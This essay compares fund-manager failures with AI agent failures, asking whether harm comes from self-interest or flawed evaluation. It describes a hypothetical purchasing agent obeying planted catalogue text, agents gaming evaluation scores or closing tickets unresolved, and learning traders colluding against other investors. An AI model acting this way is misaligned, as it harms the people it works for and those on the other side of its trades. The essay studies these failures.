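# Whether asset managers fail their clients through self-interest or through the way they are evaluated, and what carries over to AI agents

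## Who manages the money, who judges it, and three explanations of failure

Most people who own shares or bonds do not choose them. They put their savings in a fund, and a professional manager decides what the fund buys and sells. Economists call this delegated portfolio management. The saver is the principal, who delegates a task, and the manager is the agent, who carries it out with some discretion. American mutual funds (pooled funds open to the general public) held more than $22.1 trillion at the end of 2022, and 54.7 percent of US households owned them, according to industry figures in Ma, Tang and Wang's *Managerial Incentives in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2024), a survey of research on what drives fund managers.

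Managers often serve these savers badly. Some trade too much, some copy an index while charging for their judgment, some rearrange the portfolio shortly before they have to publish it, and some take risks that their clients never asked for. Researchers have explained such failures in three ways: the manager profits at the client's expense, the manager responds to a faulty measure of performance, or the manager honestly believes in a bad decision. The choice among these explanations also matters outside finance, now that companies delegate work to AI agents. Developers shape these agents by scoring what they do, even though the agents draw no salary and own no shares.

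### Fees, benchmarks and flows

A mutual fund involves two acts of delegation. Savers hire a management company, and the company hires the person who picks the investments. The company usually takes a fixed percentage of the assets it manages. Most of the theory instead recommends a performance fee that works like an option, paying more after a good result and taking nothing back after a bad one. Hedge funds, which serve wealthy and institutional clients, commonly keep a share of the profits. Within mutual fund companies, Ma and colleagues report that performance bonuses are the main way of rewarding individual managers, but these bonuses don't appear in the fund's fee schedule.

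Savers cannot observe a manager's skill or effort directly, so they judge by results. They usually compare the manager's return with a benchmark, which is an index or reference portfolio. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator, requires a mutual fund to show its returns over one, five and ten years beside those of at least one "appropriate" broad index, which the fund chooses. Funds must also disclose their holdings. A list of holdings or values on a known date is a snapshot, and investors use it to judge the whole period around that date.

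Investors then add or withdraw money based on what they have seen. These movements of money are called flows, and they respond unevenly to past returns. The best performers attract disproportionately large sums, while poor performers lose comparatively little. Because the company's fee is a percentage of assets, inflows also raise its revenue. Here, "evaluation structure" means what investors measure, when they measure it, what they compare it against, and what follows from the result.

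### One invented fund, followed for a year

Suppose a fund called Alder begins January with $500 million. Its mandate is the written statement of what the manager may do and what she should achieve. Under this mandate, she invests in shares of large American companies, may use options, and aims to beat a broad index of such shares. The management company charges 1 percent of assets a year. The manager earns a bonus if Alder beats the index over the calendar year.

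By the end of June Alder has gained 4 percent and the index 6 percent. Some investors notice the gap in the half-year report and withdraw $20 million, which brings the fund back to $500 million. In July the manager starts selling options, which here work as insurance against a fall in share prices. The buyers pay Alder $5 million, and Alder promises to cover, until late December, their losses beyond the first 10 percent on $500 million of shares. Prices rise a little, so Alder owes the buyers nothing and keeps the $5 million.

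| Return after fees | First half | Second half | Full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4.0% | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Alder without the options | 4.0% | 4.0% | 8.2% |
| Index | 6.0% | 2.0% | 8.1% |

Alder's annual report looks good because the fund beat its benchmark by about one percentage point. An investor might also check the tracking error, which is the standard deviation of the difference between the fund's return and the benchmark's. If the monthly differences have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the annual figure is about 3.5, which is unremarkable for a manager who picks her own shares. The investor might also compute the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. With safe deposits paying 4 percent, and standard deviations of 13 percent for Alder and 12 percent for the index, Alder's ratio for the year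 is 0.40, higher than the index's 0.34.

In January investors add $60 million. At a 1 percent fee, that brings the company an additional $600,000 a year. The options added only $5 million to assets, which brings in about $50,000 a year. The company therefore earns far more from the money its good record attracts than from the return itself.

The report does not show how much Alder could have lost. If the index had fallen by 30 percent in the autumn, Alder would have owed the option buyers $100 million, on top of the losses on its own shares. Investors call this tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss, which may not show in a short record. The list of holdings at the end of December also omits the options, because they had expired by then. Nearly all of Alder's lead over the index was payment for bearing this risk, but it looked like good management in both the benchmark comparison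 and the Sharpe ratio.

### Agency cost

Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) gives the standard account of the costs of delegation. It defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people (the principals) engage another person (the agent) to perform a service on their behalf and delegate some decision-making authority to that person. Agency cost is the sum of three things. The principal spends money on monitoring, which here includes budget limits, operating rules and pay policies as well as observation. The agent spends resources on bonding, which means guaranteeing that she will not take certain harmful actions, or that the principal will be compensated if she does. Because neither effort is perfect, the agent's decisions still differ from those that would serve the principal best, and the money value of that difference is the residual loss.

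At Alder, the auditors and the bonus scheme count as monitoring. A guarantee from the management company against breaches of the mandate would be bonding. The residual loss is harder to see because the investors made money. If they would have turned down the crash risk on those terms, they bore a residual loss even though the fund beat its index that year.

Jensen and Meckling measure residual loss by the divergence between the agent's *decisions* and those that would best serve the principal. They give differing interests as a reason to expect this divergence, since when both parties try to maximize their own utility, the agent will probably sometimes depart from what serves the principal. Paraphrases tend to merge the divergence with this reason for it. The *agency costs* entry in TheoryHub, an online reference work on academic theories, attributes the residual loss to a "divergence of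 interests". If a manager wants exactly what her clients want but misjudges the odds of a crash, her clients suffer a residual loss under the original definition but not under the paraphrase.

### Three explanations of the same trade

Nothing in Alder's numbers reveals why the manager sold the options.

The standard theory starts from divergent interests. The manager wanted the bonus, the clients wanted a sound portfolio, and they could not watch her closely enough to hold her to it. *Delegated portfolio management* (Stracca, 2005) surveys the theoretical work in this tradition, which treats the saver as principal and the manager as agent. It asks how the structure of the fee, the manager's limited liability for losses and her concern for her reputation affect what she does. On this view, the failure depends on a private gain, which is something of value that the manager gets outside the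 measure her clients judge her by. Commissions, diverted profits and saved effort are clear examples. A bonus fits slightly less well, because she earns it by scoring well on that measure.

Shah (2014), in *The Principal–Agent Problem in Finance*, says the problem requires both conflicting incentives and private information, so it should disappear if either is absent. In Shah's example, a shop owner who hires her husband as manager can leave him alone because he shares her incentives. If she hires someone whose incentives differ but can observe everything he does, she can write a contract that penalizes every lapse. A manager may hide an action, such as slacking, which economists call moral hazard, or a fact about himself, such as poor ability, which they call adverse selection.

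Another explanation of failure is the performance measure itself. William Goetzmann and co-authors showed that a manager can raise a Sharpe ratio, and other common performance scores, without any skill at picking investments. Alder's options are roughly this kind of trade, and they would have improved the year's figures for whoever sold them. The manager may have acted not out of greed but because she took the client's scorecard at face value and did what it rewarded. She may not even have been trying to score well, since clients who keep the managers with the best records will end up with many option sellers, whatever those managers intended. This process is called selection, and it changes the surviving population even if no agent changes its behaviour.

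Working within the standard theory, Ma and colleagues note that remedies for the agency problem often become a source of it, which supports this second view. For example, rules that require funds to publish their portfolios lead managers to tidy them before publication. Still, an observer can't tell from a tidied portfolio whether the manager wanted a bonus or simply wanted the report to look right. Anyone who blames the measure has to show that the failure would happen even without a bonus, and managers in finance nearly always have one.

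The third explanation is that the manager was wrong. She thought a fall of more than 10 percent was very unlikely, saw the $5 million as easy money, and perhaps kept her own savings in the fund. Juhani Linnainmaa and co-authors are the main proponents of this explanation, citing evidence that financial advisers make the same poor choices with their own money as with their clients'. If they are right, much of what the first explanation attributes to disloyalty is error, and a better contract or scorecard will remove it only if it also changes what the manager believes.

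More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A manager may find it easier to believe in a trade that pays her, and a trade that makes her record look good will also persuade her. Writers on agency theory disagree about how much of this the theory covers. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues, contrary to the rule in Shah, that competing incentives among humans are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal–agent problem, because an agent with the same incentives as the principal may still inadvertently act against her wishes when they lack shared information. Part of the disagreement is about what the term means. Shah uses it for the difficulty of writing a contract for an agent who might cheat, while LaCroix uses it for any case in which delegation produces something the principal did not want.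 The mistaken manager is therefore a principal–agent problem under LaCroix's definition but not under Shah's.

### Whether agency theory fits AI agents

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) defines an AI agent as a system that can plan and execute complex tasks with only limited human involvement. Developers train these systems to do well on performance measures and keep the versions that do best. The result is an optimized agent, one whose behaviour has been shaped to score well. A human manager who has survived years of annual rankings is also an optimized agent. If Alder's trade required someone who would personally receive a bonus, the finance literature on such trades has little bearing on AI, but if the scorecard alone was enough to produce the trade, that literature already describes what an AI agent might do under a similar scorecard.

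Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that an artificial agent produces residual loss even though it has no interests of its own. They imagine a purchasing agent that reorders supplies for a manufacturer. A vendor's catalogue page contains text instructing the reader to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and, with nothing to gain, places forty orders at 20 percent above the market price before the monthly review catches it. Darapaneni and colleagues trace such losses to three gaps. First, the principal cannot write the objective down completely, so an agent told to resolve customer tickets quickly may close them unresolved. Second, the agent acts on inputs that the principal never sees and would have rejected, like the catalogue page. Third, the principal sees outcomes but not the actions and reasoning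 behind them. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also argues that divergence "does not require psychological self-interest" and that the loss can be measured against the agent's mandate.

Others apply the principal–agent model to AI agents largely unchanged. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that the model's assumption of utility maximization may describe AI agents better than it describes people. Behavioural economists have long objected that people do not maximize utility as the models assume, but developers explicitly train AI agents to optimize objective functions. The theory's tools, including incentive schemes, should therefore apply to these agents too. Kolt likewise writes that, for economists, getting AI agents to pursue their goals reliably and safely is a form of principal–agent problem, though he doubts that the usual remedies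 will work.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) shows the transfer in a formal model. An AI agent divides a fixed capacity *A* between useful work *a* and an unauthorized task *b*, so that *A* = *a* + *b*. It values both the firm's expected profit and a proxy score that it earns from the unauthorized task. In the software example, the agent uses computing power to pass performance evaluations without delivering the software. Much the same mathematics would apply to a manager who divides her day between her clients' portfolio and her own affairs.

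LaCroix takes a middle position. He keeps the framework but holds that an AI agent, unlike a human one, has no inherent values, and that any conflict therefore arises because no one can specify an objective completely and correctly.

Whether an AI agent fails through self-interest depends largely on what counts as an interest. The agent that closes tickets unresolved and the agent that works on its evaluation score are doing nearly the same thing, but one camp calls it a gap in the specification while the other models it as part of the agent's utility function. These descriptions suggest different results from correcting the objective. If the fault lies only in the written objective, correcting it should end the behaviour. But if training has left the agent with a lasting tendency to pursue scores, the behaviour may continue after the correction, much as a manager who wants her bonus will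 look for another trade once the client forbids options. Darapaneni and colleagues assume that agents have no interests, and the formal model assumes that they want a high proxy score, so neither can show which assumption fits actual AI agents.

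## How to tell a failure of interest from a failure of evaluation

Alder's manager had both a bonus and a flawed scorecard, so we can't tell from her record which of them led her to sell the options. One way to find out is to remove one and keep the other. Suppose an agent that earns no money and has no wish to save effort takes over the fund, while the clients keep comparing the fund's calendar-year return with the same index. If that agent also starts selling options, the manager's personal stake was not necessary for the failure.

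This is the replacement test. The name and the procedure are this reference's own, although researchers have run experiments that fit it. It has four steps:

1. Describe the failure as conduct and loss, without a motive. "The fund sold insurance against a crash, and the clients would have refused that risk" will do. "The manager gambled with her clients' money" already contains a verdict.
2. Separate what the agent gains outside the measure from the evaluation structure.
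3. Put in a replacement that has the same information, beliefs and permitted actions and faces the same evaluation, but gains nothing outside it.
4. See whether the failure recurs. If it does, correct the measure and try again. If it survives that as well, look at what the agent believes.

The second step needs care when the manager earns a bonus, because the bonus depends entirely on the score. The test removes the bonus but keeps the score, which the clients still use to decide whether to retain the replacement, or its developer uses to decide how to retrain it.

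In 1993 the economists Gode and Sunder ran an early experiment of this kind to find out why markets work well. They replaced human traders with programs that bid at random. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) recounts that these programs allocated goods almost as efficiently as people did, but only when a budget rule stopped them from trading at a loss. Much of the efficiency therefore came from the rules of the market rather than the skill of the traders.

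### Anticipation, training and selection

A score can influence an agent's behaviour because the agent anticipates it. For example, a fund manager knows in July that a good December figure will bring her a bonus, and she picks a trade for that reason. This requires her to want the money, the praise or the job, and to foresee how the trade will affect her record.

In training, a developer scores what a program has done and then adjusts its settings to make high-scoring behavior more likely. This works even if the program doesn't foresee the score or care about it. If selling options raised the score in calm years, a program trained on those years will sell more of them. Selection doesn't even require changing an agent, since it only sorts agents that already behave differently.

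Of anticipation, selection and training, only anticipation requires an agent that wants something. People usually face all three at once, so a human track record is weak evidence of which one caused a failure. Experimenters can separate them in programs. If they freeze every program's strategy and the failure still spreads through the population, selection is responsible. Training is responsible if a single program drifts towards the failure over repeated rounds of scoring, with no rivals dropping out.

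### A worked decomposition

A hypothetical agent divides one unit of effort among measured work *x*, unmeasured work *y* and private use *z*. The work is worth √*x* + √*y* to the principal. The square roots give each kind of work diminishing returns, so the principal wants some of both. However, the principal scores the agent only on √*x*. The agent maximizes this score plus its private gain, *w*√*z*, where *w* is the strength of its private interest.

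If the payoff from each use grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent does best by dividing its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights it places on each use. So it gives a private interest with weight *w* = 0.5 a quarter as much effort as a fully rewarded task.

| Setting | *x* | *y* | *z* | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the principal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.414 | 0 |
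| Poor measure, no private gain (*w* = 0) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.414 |
| Perfect measure, private gain (*w* = 0.5) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 1.333 | 0.081 |
| Poor measure and private gain | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.894 | 0.520 |

In practice, an outsider observing this agent sees only the last row. The replacement test sets *w* to zero and keeps the measure, which moves the agent from the last row to the second. The agent stops diverting effort to private use but still neglects *y*, so only the diversion depended on private gain.

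The separate losses sum to 0.495, but the joint loss is 0.520. Private use takes 0.11 of the agent's effort under the perfect measure and 0.20 under the poor one, because under the poor measure it competes with one rewarded task instead of two. The extra 0.025 belongs to neither cause alone. This difference is small here and can change sign. With *w* = 2, the separate losses sum to 1.012 and the joint loss is 0.967. The share of the loss attributed to self-interest therefore depends on which cause is removed first.

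The neglect of *y* is a familiar result in multitask theory, which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out in 1991. In their model, an employee divides her attention among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. When the employer pays more for a measured task, the employee gives up more money by spending time on the others. A school that pays teachers by test scores can expect more test preparation and less of whatever the tests leave out. If the employer can't measure an important task at all, the best contract may include no performance pay, provided the employee will do reasonable work for a flat wage. Holmström and Milgrom's employee weighs money against her own effort, so their model doesn't separate the effect of the measure from that of self-interest. Setting *w* to zero in the example does separate them, and an agent that maximizes √*x* will put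 nothing into *y*, whatever its reason for maximizing √*x*.

### When an incomplete measure does unlimited damage

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that does nothing except raise the score it was given. A human cares about *L* attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The human always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so the robot must eventually give up some of one attribute to get more of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

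If the robot's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because as long as one is above its minimum, the robot can lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a measured attribute, and score higher.

Ending at the floor need not be a disaster, since in the worked example *y* falls to zero and the principal still has 1.000. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem identifies when the loss has no limit. For any level of human utility, however low, optimizing a fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually bring utility to that level or below if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every choice of measured attributes and every method of optimization.

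The theorem assumes that utility, the proxy and the resource constraint are continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes they cover, and that the robot either maximizes its proxy or keeps increasing it without end. It also assumes that, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction makes the state either infeasible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns usually ensure this. Compactness is necessary because without it, the robot could maximize some incomplete proxy without permanently lowering utility.

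The paper's example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but scores the system on only two of the four. Utility rises at first, then levels off and falls, whichever pair the designer picks. A principal who checks only the early results would conclude that the measure works.

In finance, it matters a great deal how bad the worst outcome can be. An agent that ignores a task can at worst leave it undone, but an option seller can owe many times the premium she collected. Still, the theorem describes the result of complete optimization, and a manager who optimizes imperfectly for a few years may stop well short of that.

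Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies for a proxy that omits attributes the human cares about. The first is to have the robot hold every omitted attribute constant. If it can, a suitable proxy tracks true utility exactly, but nobody knows how to impose this over a large and unknown set of attributes. The second is for the human to revise the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in score, and the human does best to switch it off at once. If the robot wastes no resources, the human can name the attributes that currently matter most to her per unit of resource, and change the list before the robot has changed much. Each step then leaves her better off until the most important attributes matter equally. Combining both methods leads to the best attainable state.

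### Traders that collude without intending to

A theorem can assume away private gain, but a test with working agents has to build agents that lack it. One detailed case concerns collusion, which antitrust enforcement has long tied to communication or shared intent. The working paper *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) replaced the speculators in a market model with learning programs.

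Two speculators know what an asset will be worth at the end of the period. They trade alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and investors who ignore the news and buy when the price is below its long-run average. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total order flow. Heavy trading on good news pushes the price up and reduces the speculators' profit, so they earn more if both hold back. Either could earn even more for one period by trading heavily while the other holds back.

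The programs use Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates, one for each action in each situation. After each trade the program revises one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

The parameter α, set at 0.01, controls how fast new experience displaces old, and ρ, set at 0.95, is the weight given to future rewards. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, with a probability that falls toward zero over time. Its inputs are the previous price, the asset's previous value and its current value. It cannot communicate, and its code contains no reference to a rival.

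In markets with little noise and many investors who ignore the news, the programs made about three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would make. Their earnings were roughly 10 percent higher than under ordinary competition.

Both programs learned to hold back, and to punish heavy trading by trading heavily in return. Early on, heavy trading is profitable against an opponent that acts at random, so both programs rate it highly. Once random choices become rare, both trade heavily, profits shrink, and the estimates for heavy trading fall. In situations where the last price moved only moderately, they eventually fall below the estimates for restrained trading. Both programs then hold back, which keeps price moves moderate and raises the estimates for restraint further. After a large price move, heavy trading is still the best-rated action, so if one program abandons restraint, both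 end up trading heavily and earning less for a while. Dou and colleagues confirmed this by forcing one program to trade harder for a single period. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When the programs could no longer see the previous price, the extra profits disappeared.

In noisy markets, prices reveal too little for punishment to work, and when one program was forced to deviate, the other did not respond. The programs still earned extra profits, because they shared a learning bias. If noise traders happen to buy alongside a program, the price jumps and the program takes a large loss. It then sharply lowers its estimate of that action's value and stops choosing it, so the estimate is never corrected. After a lucky gain, the program repeats the action until its estimate falls back to a realistic level. Heavy trades are the most vulnerable to noise, so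 both programs drop them too early. Each trades more cautiously than is in its own interest, but both profit because the other does the same. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

Other work has found similar biases in much simpler settings. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies algorithms playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by competing, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both compete. When both algorithms switch to competing, their payoffs fall, and each lowers its estimate of the payoff from competing. Neither has cooperated recently, so their estimates for cooperating are still high, and both go back to it. The cycle disappears when the algorithms update their estimates for all actions at the same speed.

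The programs' owners have no reason to complain about these trades, though clients on the other side do. In the low-noise simulation, each program earned about 54 units on average, and the investors who ignored the news lost about 108. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, where an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, which takes in everyone the system affects. The colluding trading programs are a failure of social alignment. They show that collusion can arise without a wish to collude, which differs from a manager betraying the people who hired her.

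### How far the simulations reach

Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by its economic effects: the traders earn more than they would under competition, and each could gain briefly by deviating at the others' expense. Brown's objection bears on whether anyone deserves blame, but it doesn't change how much investors lose.

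A more serious problem is that the simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade a second, around the clock, that is about eight months to 1,600 years. Dou and colleagues reply that firms already train such programs in simulated markets before using them. But the programs in the experiments learn side by side, and programs that two firms train separately may not arrive at compatible strategies.

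*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) simulates two sellers setting prices for consumer goods. Earlier Q-learning programs needed about a million periods to learn in this setting. A modern method, which learns from nearby prices as well as the exact one it tried, could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly price changes. In 36 percent of simulations, the learned punishments made a one-period deviation unprofitable. The simulated market is artificial, with two identical firms, predictable demand and no new entrants.

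Evidence from actual markets is thinner and comes from petrol stations. Frick summarizes a German study by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, while a station that adopted one alone saw no significant change. The rise took a couple of years. Better pricing alone can't easily explain this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show which mechanism the algorithms used. For securities, the evidence still comes from simulations. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) reports that Cont and Xiong's neural-network market-making programs also settled on spreads above the competitive level.

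Whether algorithms collude depends as much on the choice of algorithm as on the market. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, used learners that record only their own actions and payoffs and do not know that a rival exists. Pairs of identical learners with no randomness always ended up colluding. Pairs that kept making some random choices never colluded in the long run, and pairs whose randomness faded away sometimes did.

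### Weak points of the test

These results show that the outcome of the replacement test can depend on which replacement the experimenter picks. An experimenter would conclude that collusion needs intent after testing the persistently random learners, but not after testing the deterministic ones. If a failure recurs with even one reasonable replacement, private gain isn't necessary to produce it, though this doesn't prove why a particular human manager acted as she did. If the failure doesn't recur, the test shows much less, because the replacement may have been unable to produce it, like the traders that could not see past prices.

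One might also object that an agent trained to seek a score wants the score, and so is as self-interested as the manager it replaces. Korinek and Balwit call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, and note that one can infer goals from actions as readily as actions from goals. By that standard, the learning traders want profit. Dou and colleagues do call them "self-interested", though they deny that the traders have intent.

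This is consistent with the test, which removes value that the agent gets *outside* the measure. A trader that wants only its score gets no such value. The old score would become a private gain only if the agent kept pursuing it after the principal had corrected the measure. Whether AI agents acquire such interests has to be determined by experiment.

A deeper objection is that the test ignores why clients adopt measures. Clients set benchmarks and demand lists of holdings partly because they fear that managers will cheat or slack off. If every manager were loyal, some of these measures would not exist, and neither would the failures they cause. The test removes the manager's self-interest but keeps the measure, so a loss can count as a failure of evaluation even when clients adopted the measure because they distrusted managers. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, such a loss is part of the cost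 of monitoring.

This objection applies to some measures more than others. Loyal managers still differ in ability, so savers would want track records even if no manager cheated. Developers of AI agents need scores to tell the system what to do. Korinek and Balwit observe that economists usually take the agent's goals as given and look for incentives, while AI developers have to supply the goals. If an agent has nothing to gain, a measure that exists only to deter cheating might be unnecessary, but one that conveys the task has to stay, even if it leaves out part of the task.

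### Five verdicts

| Verdict | What the test finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needs private gain | The failure stops once the agent gains nothing outside the measure | Effort diverted to private use |
| Recurs under the measure | A replacement facing the same score fails again, and a better measure stops it | Neglect of unmeasured work |
| Recurs through selection | No agent changes, but agents that fail make up a growing share of the survivors | Option sellers after several calm years |
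| Mistaken belief | The failure outlasts both the private gain and the faulty measure, and stops when someone corrects the belief | A loyal manager who underestimates the odds of a crash |
| Mixed | The size of the failure depends on causes acting together | The agent with a poor measure and a private interest |

Evaluation may itself cause a mistaken belief. The timid traders in noisy markets, for example, underrate heavy trading because of how they learned from their profits. Correcting a single estimate by hand would help only until the same learning process distorted it again.

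When both failures contribute, a range for each one's contribution is more accurate than a share. In the worked example, the principal loses 0.081 to private gain if the measure is perfect and 0.106 if it is poor. The principal loses 0.414 to the poor measure without the private interest and 0.439 with it. A principal who can make only one repair should therefore start with the measure in this case. A stronger private interest would reverse the order. At *w* = 2, removing the private gain recovers 0.553, while correcting the measure recovers only 0.369.

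## Failures that need someone's private gain

Some failures happen only when someone gains privately from them. In each, value moves from the client's account to someone outside it, such as a favoured customer, a broker or the management company, without improving any measure of the account's performance. The transfer usually lowers the fund's return, so a manager who cared only about her measured performance would avoid it.

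### Late trading

In September 2003 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, accused the hedge fund Canary Capital Partners of buying mutual fund shares at prices that were already out of date. Most American funds calculate one price a day, as of 4 p.m. in New York, by dividing the value of their investments by the number of shares. Since 1968 a federal rule has required them to fill each order at the next price they calculate after receiving it. Someone who orders at 5 p.m. on Monday should therefore get Tuesday's price. A late trader gets Monday's price instead, so if good news arrives after 4 p.m., he can buy shares for less than they are worth.

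When a trader buys fund shares at an outdated price, the other shareholders pay for his profit. *How scandal may bilk Mom & Pop* (Sahadi, 2003) gives an example from the finance professor Geert Rouwenhorst. Four people each own one $10 share in a fund that invests in Europe. After the European markets close on Monday, news arrives that will raise the value of the fund's holdings by 25 percent. A trader then buys a share at Monday's price, and the fund has no time to invest his $10 before prices rise.

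| | Without the trader | With the trader |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 4 | 5 |
| Fund's value on Monday | $40 | $50 |
| Gain on European holdings | $10 | $10 |
| Fund's value on Tuesday | $50 | $60 |
| Value per share on Tuesday | $12.50 | $12.00 |

The trader sells on Tuesday and makes $2, and each of the four long-term shareholders loses 50 cents. The amounts are the same if he orders before 4 p.m., using news that the European prices don't yet reflect. This practice, called market timing, was legal.

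The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Complaint* (2005) against a broker at Banc of America Securities describes how Canary allegedly obtained the old price. From about May 2001, Canary sent the broker's team a list of "proposed" trades before 4 p.m., and the team filled in and time-stamped order tickets for them. After 4 p.m., a Canary trader called to confirm or cancel. The team sent the confirmed tickets for processing with their early time stamps and threw the others away. Canary could therefore wait for the evening's news before deciding whether to trade at the 4 p.m. price. That summer, the bank's technicians installed a terminal in Canary's offices that accepted orders at the 4 p.m. price until 6:30 p.m., and a second in a trader's home.

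Canary paid for this access. According to the complaint, Canary paid the bank a yearly fee of 1 percent of its assets in Nations Funds, the bank's own fund family, and 0.5 percent of its assets in other funds traded through the terminal. The broker received part of that fee. Canary also paid interest on borrowed money and agreed to leave millions of dollars in Nations Funds for the long term, where the money would keep generating management fees.

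Canary, which Edward Stern ran, settled with Spitzer for $40 million (Los Angeles Times, 2003). Canary and Stern neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing (CNN/Money, 2003). In 2005 the SEC settled its case against the bank's subsidiaries. Its order, *Banc of America Capital Management, LLC, BACAP Distributors, LLC*, found that the management company that advised Nations Funds had let certain clients time its funds from as early as July 2000 without telling other investors. The SEC put the settlement at $375 million, with $250 million in returned improper gains and $125 million in penalties. These sums cover market timing as well as late trading.

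### What late trading cost, and why the score didn't stop it

The most detailed estimate of the losses comes from Zitzewitz's *How Widespread is Late Trading in Mutual Funds?* (2003, revised 2004). Investors who decide before 4 p.m. can't know what the market will do that evening, so Zitzewitz checked whether each day's flows into funds matched movements after the close in S&P 500 futures, which are contracts on an index of large American companies. He found that they did. In international funds, a 1 percent rise in the futures between 4:15 and 9 p.m. went with additional inflows of about 0.3 percent of a fund's assets. Movements after 9 p.m. had no such relationship with that day's flows.

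From these figures, he estimated that late traders took 0.038 percent of assets a year from international funds and 0.009 percent from US share funds between 1998 and 2003. Extended to the whole industry, that comes to about $400 million a year. He found statistically significant evidence of late trading in 39 of 66 fund families.

Investment Executive's *Late trading of funds may be more prevalent than believed* reported that John Rea, chief economist of the fund industry's trade association, attributed the findings in Zitzewitz's first draft to a quirk in the data. Daily flow data do have a known problem, since most funds report a day late. But if Zitzewitz had corrected for this wrongly, flows should also have matched market movements after 9 p.m., and they did not. The pattern was three times stronger in fund families that regulators had cited for allowing late trading, and it disappeared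 once the investigation became public. The $400 million estimate is less certain, because the sample covered only 48 percent of the assets in the kinds of fund he studied.

Late trading lowers a fund's return, and investors judge funds by their returns. GAO's *Mutual Fund Trading Abuses* (2005), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that SEC officials had not examined funds for market timing before September 2003, partly because they expected companies to control frequent trading for their own financial benefit, since it could hurt returns.

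The officials were right about the direction of that incentive but seem to have overestimated its strength. If an international fund had $1 billion in assets, charged a 1 percent fee and was diluted at the average rate Zitzewitz found, its shareholders would lose $380,000 a year, but the company would lose only about $3,800 in fees. The fund's return would fall by 0.038 percentage points, which hardly anyone would notice. If the trader left $10 million in another of the company's funds, also at 1 percent, the company would earn $100,000 a year. The effect on the fund's score is therefore far too weak a deterrent to outweigh the payment.

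Suppose an AI agent decides which orders to accept. It gains nothing from the payment, and its developer scores it on the fund's return. Accepting late orders would lower its score slightly, so it has no reason to accept them. Under the replacement test, late trading therefore needs private gain.

Replacing a person works only if the replacement controls the point where the favour takes place. Zitzewitz notes that some funds apparently knew about frequent trading but not that the orders arrived late, because brokers and other intermediaries added the late orders while totalling the day's trades. In a 2003 SEC survey, just over 10 percent of 88 large fund families admitted to knowing about late trading in their funds. In the other families, replacing the portfolio manager would not have stopped late trading as long as a broker could still sell access.

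An agent's decision also depends on how the company scores it. An agent scored on fee revenue would accept Canary's terms, because the long-term deposit would raise its score.

### Commissions, favoured funds and saved effort

An adviser who earns a commission faces a simpler version of the same temptation. Suppose two funds hold identical shares. One charges 0.5 percent a year, and the other charges 1.25 percent and pays the adviser $4,000 for placing a client's $100,000 in it. The second fund costs the client an extra $750 in the first year and returns less after fees, so no honest comparison of performance favours it. An AI agent that receives no commission has no reason to recommend that fund unless it believes the fund is better. Some advisers apparently do believe this about such products, since they buy them for themselves.

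Fund companies can earn something similar from trading. Some brokers return part of their trading commissions to the fund company as research or other services, known as soft dollars. Because the fund pays the commissions, the company gains when the fund trades more than it should. Zitzewitz thought this excess trading, although legal, probably cost investors more than late trading did. The company also gains by charging active fees for a portfolio that closely follows an index, but that failure depends partly on the benchmark.

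Favouritism within a fund family is harder to classify. Suppose a company runs two funds of $100 million each, and both would return 8 percent. The company gives one fund the better side of several trades between them, which moves $2 million to it from the other. The funds now return 10 and 6 percent. If the favoured fund charges 1.5 percent and the other 0.5 percent, the company earns about $20,000 a year more in fees on that $2 million. Clients of the second fund have lost the $2 million, and their fund's record is worse.

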